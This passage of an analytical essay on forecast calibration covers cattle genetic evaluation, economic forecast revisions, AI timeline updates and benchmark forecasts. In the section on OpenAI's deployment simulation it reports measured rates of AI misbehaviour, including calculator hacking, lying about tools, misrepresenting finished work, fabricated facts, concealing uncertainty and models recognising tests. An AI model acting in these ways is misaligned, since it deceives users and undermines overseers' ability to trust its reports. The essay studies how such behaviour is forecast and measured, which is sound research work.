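| Complete pedigree | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 25% pedigree errors | −0.13 | +0.04 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 40% pedigree errors | −0.18 | +0.07 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Isolated herd with the best animals | −0.84 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Isolated herd with the worst animals | +1.42 | +0.01 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

When the pedigree contained errors, the method estimated a level bias with the wrong sign. In the isolated herds, it missed a very large bias almost completely. Pardo and colleagues had put the best third of the animals in the herd with the best conditions and the worst third in the herd with the worst, and each herd then bred its own bulls. The prediction model could not separate good genes from good conditions. It estimated that the best herd's conditions raised performance by 3.41 units relative to the worst herd's, when the true difference was 2, so it underrated the best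 herd's animals. More records from the same isolated herds did not help the model separate the two effects, so the later predictions barely differed from the earlier ones.

The method estimated the slopes and accuracy ratios better. The true slopes in the table are all fairly close to 1, which makes this an easy test on average, but the estimated and true slopes were also correlated across repeated simulations, at about 0.6 to 0.8.

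The LR method's slope can still suggest inflation when predictions are deflated. Bermann, Legarra and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of single‐step GBLUP genomic predictions from threshold models*, simulated deaths among chickens. For predictions that used DNA, the true slope averaged 1.12 (deflation), but the LR method gave 0.95 (slight inflation). It also estimated the level bias at 0.07, when the true value was 0.26. These averages come from only five simulations, though the slopes varied little between them.

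A large revision or an LR slope far from 1 is therefore a reason to look for a fault, but an LR slope of 1 with no change in the average is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Predictable revisions

The LR method applies the more general principle that a forecaster who makes good use of her information cannot predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her forecast next month, she should raise it now. Her next revision should therefore be unrelated to anything she already knows, including her current forecast and her last revision. She may still know that the revision will be large, for example because an important report comes out next week.

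Economists usually test this principle with outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed the regression

outcome − new forecast = c + d × (new forecast − old forecast)

Frank and colleagues applied this test to earnings forecasts. There, a positive d means that forecasters revise too little, and a negative d means that they revise too much. If forecasters have all the available information and use it well, c and d are both zero.

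Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that average forecasts reacted too slowly to news, in the United States and other countries. They attributed this to how information reaches people. Suppose every economist forecasts 2% inflation, then news arrives that justifies a forecast of 4%, but only half of them hear it. The average forecast rises to 3%. The revision and the expected error are both 1 point, so d = 1. In general, if a share s of forecasters misses the news in each period, d = s / (1 − s). Each forecaster used the information she had correctly, but anyone who tracks the average forecast can predict its error.

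A variant of the test regresses each revision on the one before it, so it requires no outcome. If half of the remaining economists hear the news in the next quarter, the average forecast rises again, from 3% to 3.5%, and a revision of 1 point is followed by one of half a point in the same direction. Several revisions in the same direction are therefore a sign of slow updating, and we can look for them years before the forecast event.

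Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, found that forecasters of inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth stay too close to their own past forecasts. He argues that this rules out Coibion and Gorodnichenko's explanation at the individual level, so missing information may not be the whole cause.

The tests also assume that people revise their predictions in much the same way throughout the record. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, ran the regression separately for 24 professional forecasters of American inflation, using surveys from 1969 to 2014, and found that the coefficients changed over time. A single coefficient for the whole period may therefore describe no part of it well, and adjusting a forecaster's next prediction because she revised too little in the past could make it worse.

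### How language models revise

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to language models. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The score is the slope from regressing the change in a model's stated probability on its first probability. Since the change is the later probability minus the first, the score equals the LR slope minus 1. For example, if a model moves from 60% to 70% on one question and from 40% to 30% on another, its score is 1 and the LR slope is 2.

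A positive score shows that the model tends to move further in the direction its first prediction leaned. But as with the cattle, comparing two predictions does not identify the faulty one. The first prediction may have been too cautious, or the model's reasoning may simply have reinforced it, and we need the outcomes to tell which.

*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* uses a different slope that does require outcomes. Seven models answered each question four times, first with no evidence and then with three increasingly detailed summaries. The "update slope" is the slope of a line fitted to the four probabilities a model assigned to the actual outcome, so it measures how much that probability rises per step.

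A model that starts close to the right answer has little room to improve, so a steeper slope does not necessarily mean a better forecaster. If the probability never falls from one step to the next, the slope cannot exceed 0.4 times the distance from the starting probability to 100%. That limit is 20 percentage points per step for a model that starts at 50%, but only 4 for one that starts at 90%. This makes raw slopes hard to compare, although the seven models' slopes were far below the limit.

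The leak described earlier, in which someone who knows the outcome chooses the evidence, mattered more. On 40 questions from Manifold, the average probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 52% to 57% when the language model that wrote the summaries had no access to the outcomes, and to 69% when it did. Access to the outcomes made the update slopes roughly four times as steep. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because a model without access may produce weaker evidence on questions whose decisive facts emerged late.

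How well the slopes predicted later accuracy also depended on the starting point. Models that had moved towards the truth by the third answer tended to have better Brier scores on the fourth, and this relationship was about three times as strong after adjusting for the Brier score of the first answer. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in the final scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. If two models revise their forecasts on different questions, any difference between their revisions therefore mostly reflects the questions.

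Noise in a model's first answers lowers the Martingale Score, just as it lowers a calibration slope. In the update-slope experiment, each first forecast was the average of three answers, and noise made up only about 4% of the variance in these forecasts.

### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have no agreed outcome yet, unlike the many forecasts of benchmark scores that have already resolved. For now, we can check the predicted dates only against later versions of the same forecasts.

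The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its forecasts several times. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that when the group began writing its scenario *AI 2027*, the scenario's timeline was similar to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. A reader commented on the update that the two forecasters' dates now lay between their original ones and those of the previous quarter, which means they had moved later and then part of the way back. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier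 again.

These revisions show that the forecasters respond to new evidence. The revisions have not all gone in one direction, as they might if the forecasters updated too slowly, but there are too few of them to show much more. If each revision were equally likely to move the predicted date earlier or later, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

Repeated revisions of the prediction for one question do not yield a calibration slope either. The slope compares differences between early predictions with differences between later ones, and one question has only one early prediction. Treating each update as the early prediction for the next gives misleading results. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2030 and each revision moves her date one year earlier or later with equal probability. Her revisions are unpredictable, so the slope should be 1. After two revisions there are two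 pairs of consecutive dates. The line through them has a slope of 1 if both revisions went the same way and −1 if they did not, so the average slope is 0. The average is still 0 after three revisions, and it approaches 1 only slowly as the series gets longer.

Estimating a slope requires forecasts on many questions at the same two dates. For example, one could take several hundred Metaculus questions and regress the July forecasts on the January ones. Questions about AI would again provide less information than the same number of independent questions, because their forecasts tend to move together. A crowd's forecast can also change because different people are taking part, or lag behind the news because some forecasters have not updated their answers.

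A calibrated forecaster's predicted date should usually move later for as long as the event doesn't happen. Suppose she thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in each year that begins without it. Her expected date is year 10. If the first year passes without the event, her expected date becomes year 11. At the start, there was a 90% chance of this one-year delay and a 10% chance that the event would happen in year 1, nine years earlier than expected. These balance, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. But someone who studies only events that haven't happened yet will see only the delays, and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster's original dates were too early.

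Forecasters of AI usually publish medians, and changes in a median need not average to zero, even when we include cases where the event happens. In the same example, the median is year 7. Over the first year, it has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving six years earlier because the event happens, so on average it moves 0.3 years later. A small drift towards later dates is therefore not a sign of error, but a move from late 2029 to mid-2028 requires new evidence or a change in the model.

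The size of the revisions can also be informative, even for one question. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could rise if the dates moved later. This agrees with the mathematics, since a calibrated forecaster's expected squared revision to the expected date equals the expected fall in variance. If her standard deviation is three years, the variance is 9, which is also the sum of the squares of four revisions of one and a half years. A forecaster who keeps making revisions of that size without becoming much more certain was probably too confident at the start, or is overreacting to news. One question can give only a hint of this, because even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes revise more than she expected.

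None of these checks can detect an error that persists through every update. For example, the AI Futures Project's original model used time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation, measures time horizons on a set of test tasks. If success on such tasks is a poor guide to when a company could do without its engineers, every forecast from the model will share that error, even if its revisions look reasonable.

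## Predicted and measured rates of model misbehaviour

A developer that predicts how often its chatbot will misbehave can check the prediction within weeks of release, whereas forecasts of general AI may go unchecked for years. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a method they call deployment simulation. An unreleased model answers real conversations that users had with its predecessor, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of its production rate, or how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They published 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 alongside the measured rates, which is enough to estimate a calibration slope.

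### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, which for GPT-5.4 was GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
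4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader for each behaviour and count the bad replies. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real replies.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. For these, the grader (GPT-5) also reads the model's private reasoning.

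The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The study also left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data, so its rates may not apply to them.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect a test, and detecting one could change its behaviour. When the team had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

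The audit in the third step matters because nobody can forecast the rate of a behaviour they haven't thought of. The only new misbehaviour the team knows of in these releases is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team reports that the audit would have found it before release, but they ran that check afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 replies, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the team's assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases in the sample.

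### When the team made its forecasts

OpenAI published its first forecasts for 11 kinds of disallowed content in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 5, 2026). It estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies.

The paper states that all 20 forecasts were registered on March 6, before the model's release, but Fortune (2026) reported that the model was rolling out on March 5. The paper's measurement window supports the March 5 date, since it opened on March 12, seven days after release. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the forecasts were still registered before the window opened.

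The later revision matters more. The paper's main results use the April 20 forecasts, which the team registered a day before it first looked at the outcomes. By then the public had been using the model for six weeks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

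The revision brought some forecasts closer to the outcome and moved others further away. For sexual content, the forecast rose from 47.1 to 92.1 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 110.2. For harassment, it fell from 46.6 to 36.5, and the measured rate was 63.4. Across the 11 kinds of disallowed content, measured rates averaged 1.8 times the forecasts in the system card and 1.5 times the April forecasts (geometric means). This comparison is rough because the measurements may have changed in between. GPT-5.2's own rate for sexual content is 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the paper.

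Ten of the eleven measured rates were higher than the card's forecasts. OpenAI had expected them to be lower, because ChatGPT has safeguards besides the model's training.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The study covers 60 prediction-outcome pairs, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On a log scale, the predicted and measured rates correlated at 0.91, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were blind to the outcomes, because the team made the other 40 in retrospect.

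A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change baseline, which predicts that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in GPT-5.2.

The team also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. It covers nine of the 20 behaviours. To score a forecast rate p, they used

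−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of bad replies in a sample of N. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

The team averaged the difference in score between the simulation and each alternative across behaviours. The p-value is how often this average would favour the simulation at least as strongly if each behaviour's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

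| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No row gives good evidence that the simulation beat the no-change baseline overall. In the final analysis, the simulation scored better than that baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours but had a worse average score. The result against the Challenging Prompts baseline is stronger, but the team corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say the final p-value should not count as confirmation.

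The averages depend heavily on a few behaviours, because this scoring rule gives common ones more weight. Compared with the no-change baseline, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and best on lying about tools. The mistyped old rate was for fabricated facts, and with that wrong figure the simulation had a better average score than the baseline.

### Large changes

The simulation looks better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Over three successive releases, there were 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 in the rates of the nine behaviours covered by Challenging Prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%).

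Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a change. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

Williams and colleagues also split the behaviours by whether their rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They report that the simulation predicted the GPT-5.4 rate more closely than the GPT-5.2 rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed this much, but for only three of the other nine. However, selecting behaviours by their outcomes favours any forecast that predicts change, because the GPT-5.2 rate is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group.

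A developer does not know in advance which rates will change, so it is fairer to select behaviours by predicted change than by measured change. The simulation's rate differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. If OpenAI had relied on the simulation for only these eight, its predictions would have been closer to the measured rate than the no-change baseline for four of them and further away for the other four.

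### The calibration slope for 20 behaviours

The table gives the final figures for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies. The last column is the measured rate divided by the predicted rate.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Predicted | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
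| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
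| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Mentioning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
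| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

The paper does not report a calibration slope. The regressions below are new calculations from the rates in this table, using base-10 logarithms.

For the simulation, the fitted line is

log(measured) = 0.42 + 0.80 × log(predicted)

The slope is about 0.80, with a standard error of 0.10. A tenfold difference between two predictions went with about a 6.4-fold difference in the measured rates, so the predictions somewhat exaggerated the differences between rates. The predictions were also too low on average, since the geometric mean of the ratio of measured to predicted rates was 1.48.

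The Mincer-Zarnowitz test checks both faults together. The squared errors add up to 2.84 for the predictions and 1.89 for the fitted line, so

F = [(2.84 − 1.89) / 2] / [1.89 / 18] = 4.5

which gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is moderate evidence of miscalibration, but it doesn't establish inflation, because the 95% interval for the slope alone runs from 0.58 to 1.02. The test also treats the behaviours as independent, although all 20 forecasts came from the same simulation.

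The predicted total was more accurate than the typical individual forecast. The 20 predicted rates add up to 1,222 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the measured rates add up to 1,444, only 18% more. The most common behaviours account for most of this total, and the simulation predicted most of them fairly well.

Calculator hacking contributes about 60% of the squared error on the log scale. The next table shows how much the results depend on it. "Typical error" is the root mean square error on the log scale, converted back to a factor.

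| Forecast | Slope (standard error) | Measured / predicted | Joint p-value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all 20 | 0.80 (0.10) | 1.48 | 0.03 | 2.4 times |
| Simulation, without calculator hacking | 0.92 (0.08) | 1.29 | 0.09 | 1.7 times |
| No change, all 20 | 0.88 (0.12) | 1.16 | 0.42 | 2.1 times |
| No change, without calculator hacking | 0.89 (0.12) | 1.10 | 0.58 | 2.1 times |

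Without calculator hacking, the simulation's slope is close to 1 and its typical error is smaller than the no-change baseline's. But that doesn't justify excluding calculator hacking, since a developer runs the simulation partly to avoid surprises like this one.

Across all 20 behaviours, the no-change baseline has a calibration slope closer to 1 than the simulation's, and it comfortably passes the joint test, even though it uses no information about GPT-5.4. It does well because most of these rates differ far more between behaviours than between models. When rates vary this way, a good calibration slope is weak evidence that a developer understands its new model.

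Sampling error in the forecasts explains little of the simulation's low slope. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, the extremism forecast was based on only two or three bad replies, but forecasts for the common behaviours were based on hundreds. Across all 20 behaviours, sampling error would make up about 3% of the variance of the log predictions, and removing it would raise the slope from 0.80 to about 0.83.

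### Predicting the change

One can remove the lasting differences between behaviours by regressing the measured change on the predicted change:

log(measured / old) = c + d × log(predicted / old)

For all 20 behaviours, the slope d is 0.45 (standard error 0.25), so a predicted doubling would correspond to an actual increase of about 37%, ignoring the constant term. Excluding calculator hacking, d is 0.96 (standard error 0.22), so predicted changes were about the right size on average.

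This regression is flawed because the old rate appears on both sides. If OpenAI had overestimated an old rate by chance, both the predicted and the measured change would look like a fall, even if the simulation had no skill. An error with variance V in the log of the old rate adds V to both the numerator and the denominator of the slope. If, without this error, the predicted and measured changes were unrelated and the predicted changes had variance V, the slope would be V / (V + V) = 0.5.

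Regressing the new rate on both the simulated rate and the old rate helps to check for this, because it estimates what the simulation adds among behaviours with the same old rate. The coefficients are 0.45 for the simulation and 0.43 for the old rate. Without calculator hacking, they are 0.94 and −0.02, so the old rate adds almost nothing. The shared old rate therefore does not seem to have produced the earlier result. The standard errors are 0.2 or more, though, so 20 behaviours are too few to determine how much weight each forecast deserves.

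### Sources of error

A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce ChatGPT faithfully, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

measured / forecast = (measured / simulated on GPT-5.4 conversations) × (simulated on GPT-5.4 conversations / simulated on GPT-5.2 conversations)

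The first ratio reflects the simulated environment, and the second reflects the mix of conversations. If one is above 1 and the other is below it, their errors offset each other, so the total error can be smaller than either.

The team's imperfect reproduction of the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect reproduction, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The mix of conversations could therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the roughly 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The team suspects the environments differed because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this, but only another set of forecasts can show whether the fix works.

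The GPT-5.2 conversations were also somewhat old, since they ended on January 31, almost five weeks before GPT-5.4 came out. The team now thinks more recent conversations would probably have been better, because rates changed so much from week to week. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's instructions.

Forecasts for disallowed content were too low by a similar factor for all three models. Across the nine behaviours that Challenging Prompts covers, the geometric mean ratio of measured to forecast rates was 1.33 for GPT-5.1, 1.42 for GPT-5.2 and 1.34 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecasts for these behaviours by the average of the first two ratios would have removed almost all of their level bias on the log scale. The ratio for harassment was especially consistent, at 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7, but the ratio for hate fell from 1.9 for GPT-5.1 to 0.6 for GPT-5.2.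 Correcting each behaviour separately would therefore be less reliable than applying one correction to the whole group.

A developer can also estimate the environment's effect before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates are known. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 in simulation and 56.0 in real use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the measured 63.4. But over the same nine behaviours, this correction reduces the typical error only from a factor of 1.70 to 1.63. The correction relies on the simulation distorting both models' rates in the same way, as Li and Ji's simulated experiments relied on equal errors in both groups.

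### Turning a stress test into a forecast

To get a production rate from Challenging Prompts, the team took each of the nine behaviours separately and fitted

log(production rate) = β + α × log(unsafe rate on the test)

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test result. This is a kind of recalibration, and it estimates two numbers from only three models.

Sexual content shows what can go wrong.

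| Model | Unsafe answers on the test | Production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | Forecast 53.9, measured 110.2 |

Among the three earlier models, those with worse test results happened to have lower production rates. Recalibrating the line on these figures gives a slope of −0.96. Because GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, the recalibrated line predicted a fall in the production rate. The rate rose, which was the direction indicated by the test results before recalibration.

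For non-violent wrongdoing, the prediction was too low because it relied on extrapolation. The earlier models gave unsafe answers to between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts, but GPT-5.4 gave none. The team had to replace zero with a small positive rate before taking its logarithm. The line then predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. On extremism, none of the four models gave unsafe answers, so the line had no meaningful differences to fit. It predicted 0.1 incidents per 100,000, and the measured rate was 4.6.

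Those three behaviours account for nearly all of the simulation's net advantage in score over Challenging Prompts. The comparison therefore shows that the simulation beat this particular way of converting test results into rates. Another conversion might do better, such as one that requires the same slope for every behaviour, so that one odd result has less influence. The stress test is also useful for finding serious failures that ordinary conversations rarely provoke.

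### Agents that use tools

The environment is harder to reproduce when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call depends on files and servers that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model, shown a real and a simulated session, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those resources, the rate was 11.6%.

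Realism of this kind does not guarantee accurate rates, because the second model may miss differences that affect behaviour. As a more direct check, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. They also used the sessions to forecast rates for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in this simulation. The paper gives no measured rates for GPT-5.5, so those forecasts remain unchecked.

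### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates of 19 behaviours in those replies with the rates in production.

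WildChat gave a rough idea of which behaviours were common. Its rates correlated with production rates at 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. For the three models in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

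Sheahan and Carroll describe the WildChat predictions as close to proportional, because the best-fit line had a slope of 1.2. Their text does not state which rate was on which axis. If they regressed production rates on WildChat rates, 1.2 is the calibration slope and the predictions were slightly deflated. If they did the reverse, the calibration slope follows from the rule that the two slopes multiply to the squared correlation:

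0.65² / 1.2 = 0.35

A tenfold difference in WildChat rates would then correspond to only a 2.2-fold difference in production, so WildChat would severely inflate the differences. The first reading fits the use of WildChat as the predictor, but it needs to be confirmed before anyone uses the figure to correct new forecasts.

The predictions were much worse for six behaviours that mainly concern agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other behaviours. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. WildChat is a poor source for forecasting how agents behave because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and the conversations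 date from before people commonly used chatbots for long tasks with tools.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because it is hard to tell from an answer alone that a model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, also ranked, the two orders were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Both rankings come from test results, so their agreement does not test calibration. Checking the predicted rates would require production data from the other three companies.

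## Forecasts of AI capability and the scores that followed

Checking a predicted rate of misbehaviour requires a developer's private data. Outsiders can check forecasts of capability more easily, because many of them concern benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with published scores. But few capability forecasts have resolved so far. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its calibration.

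### Thirteen forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He compared the forecasts with the later scores in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest ran a larger survey, asking 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) gives a separate crowd forecast for one of the survey's benchmarks.

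The newest forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute published them in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Made | Quantity | Due | Predicted | Outcome |
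|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 2021 | MATH (competition mathematics) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind | 2021 | MMLU (exams in many subjects) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | 2021 | CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Hypermind | 2021 | Something Something v2 (video recognition) | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | December 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
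| AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | December 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | December 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | December 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | December 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
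| AI Digest | Winter 2024–25 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | FrontierMath | December 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Expert panel | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming) | December 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon | December 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

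The median expert expected the best score on the programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leaders had each solved one.

With only 15 problems, luck matters. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best score, which usually benefits from luck when there are many scores. But the 19-point miss is weaker evidence about the growth of programming ability than it seems.

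AI models are close to passing the time-horizon forecast. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The increase from 1.5 hours to that level is nearly nine-tenths of the predicted rise on a log scale.

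Both forecasts are due in December 2026. A record score can rise before then but not fall, so a forecast can be shown to be too low before the deadline, but not too high. A slope calculated before then would be biased in the way Lehmann described for questions that resolve early.

### A slope from eight scores

Eight of the forecasts have reached their deadlines and concern percentage scores from one survey or the other. (The second FrontierMath forecast shares its outcome with the first, so it adds little.) The average prediction is 57.9% and the average outcome 67.0%, a level bias of −9.1 points. The products of the predictions' and outcomes' differences from these averages add up to 1,837, and the squared differences of the predictions add up to 3,676, so

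b = 1,837 / 3,676 = 0.50

a = 67.0 − 0.50 × 57.9 = 38

The standard error of the slope is 0.16. The squared errors add up to 2,151 for the predictions and 571 for the fitted line, so the Mincer-Zarnowitz test gives

F = [(2,151 − 571) / 2] / [571 / 6] = 8.3

with a p-value of about 0.02. Taken at face value, the forecasts were too low on average and also exaggerated the differences between benchmarks.

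The result would have been different if the deadline had been one day earlier. The best score on MATH was about 7% until a model called Minerva reached 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. With a June 29 deadline, the MATH outcome would have been 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. The slope for all eight forecasts would then have been 1.03, the level bias −3.7 points and the p-value about 0.6.

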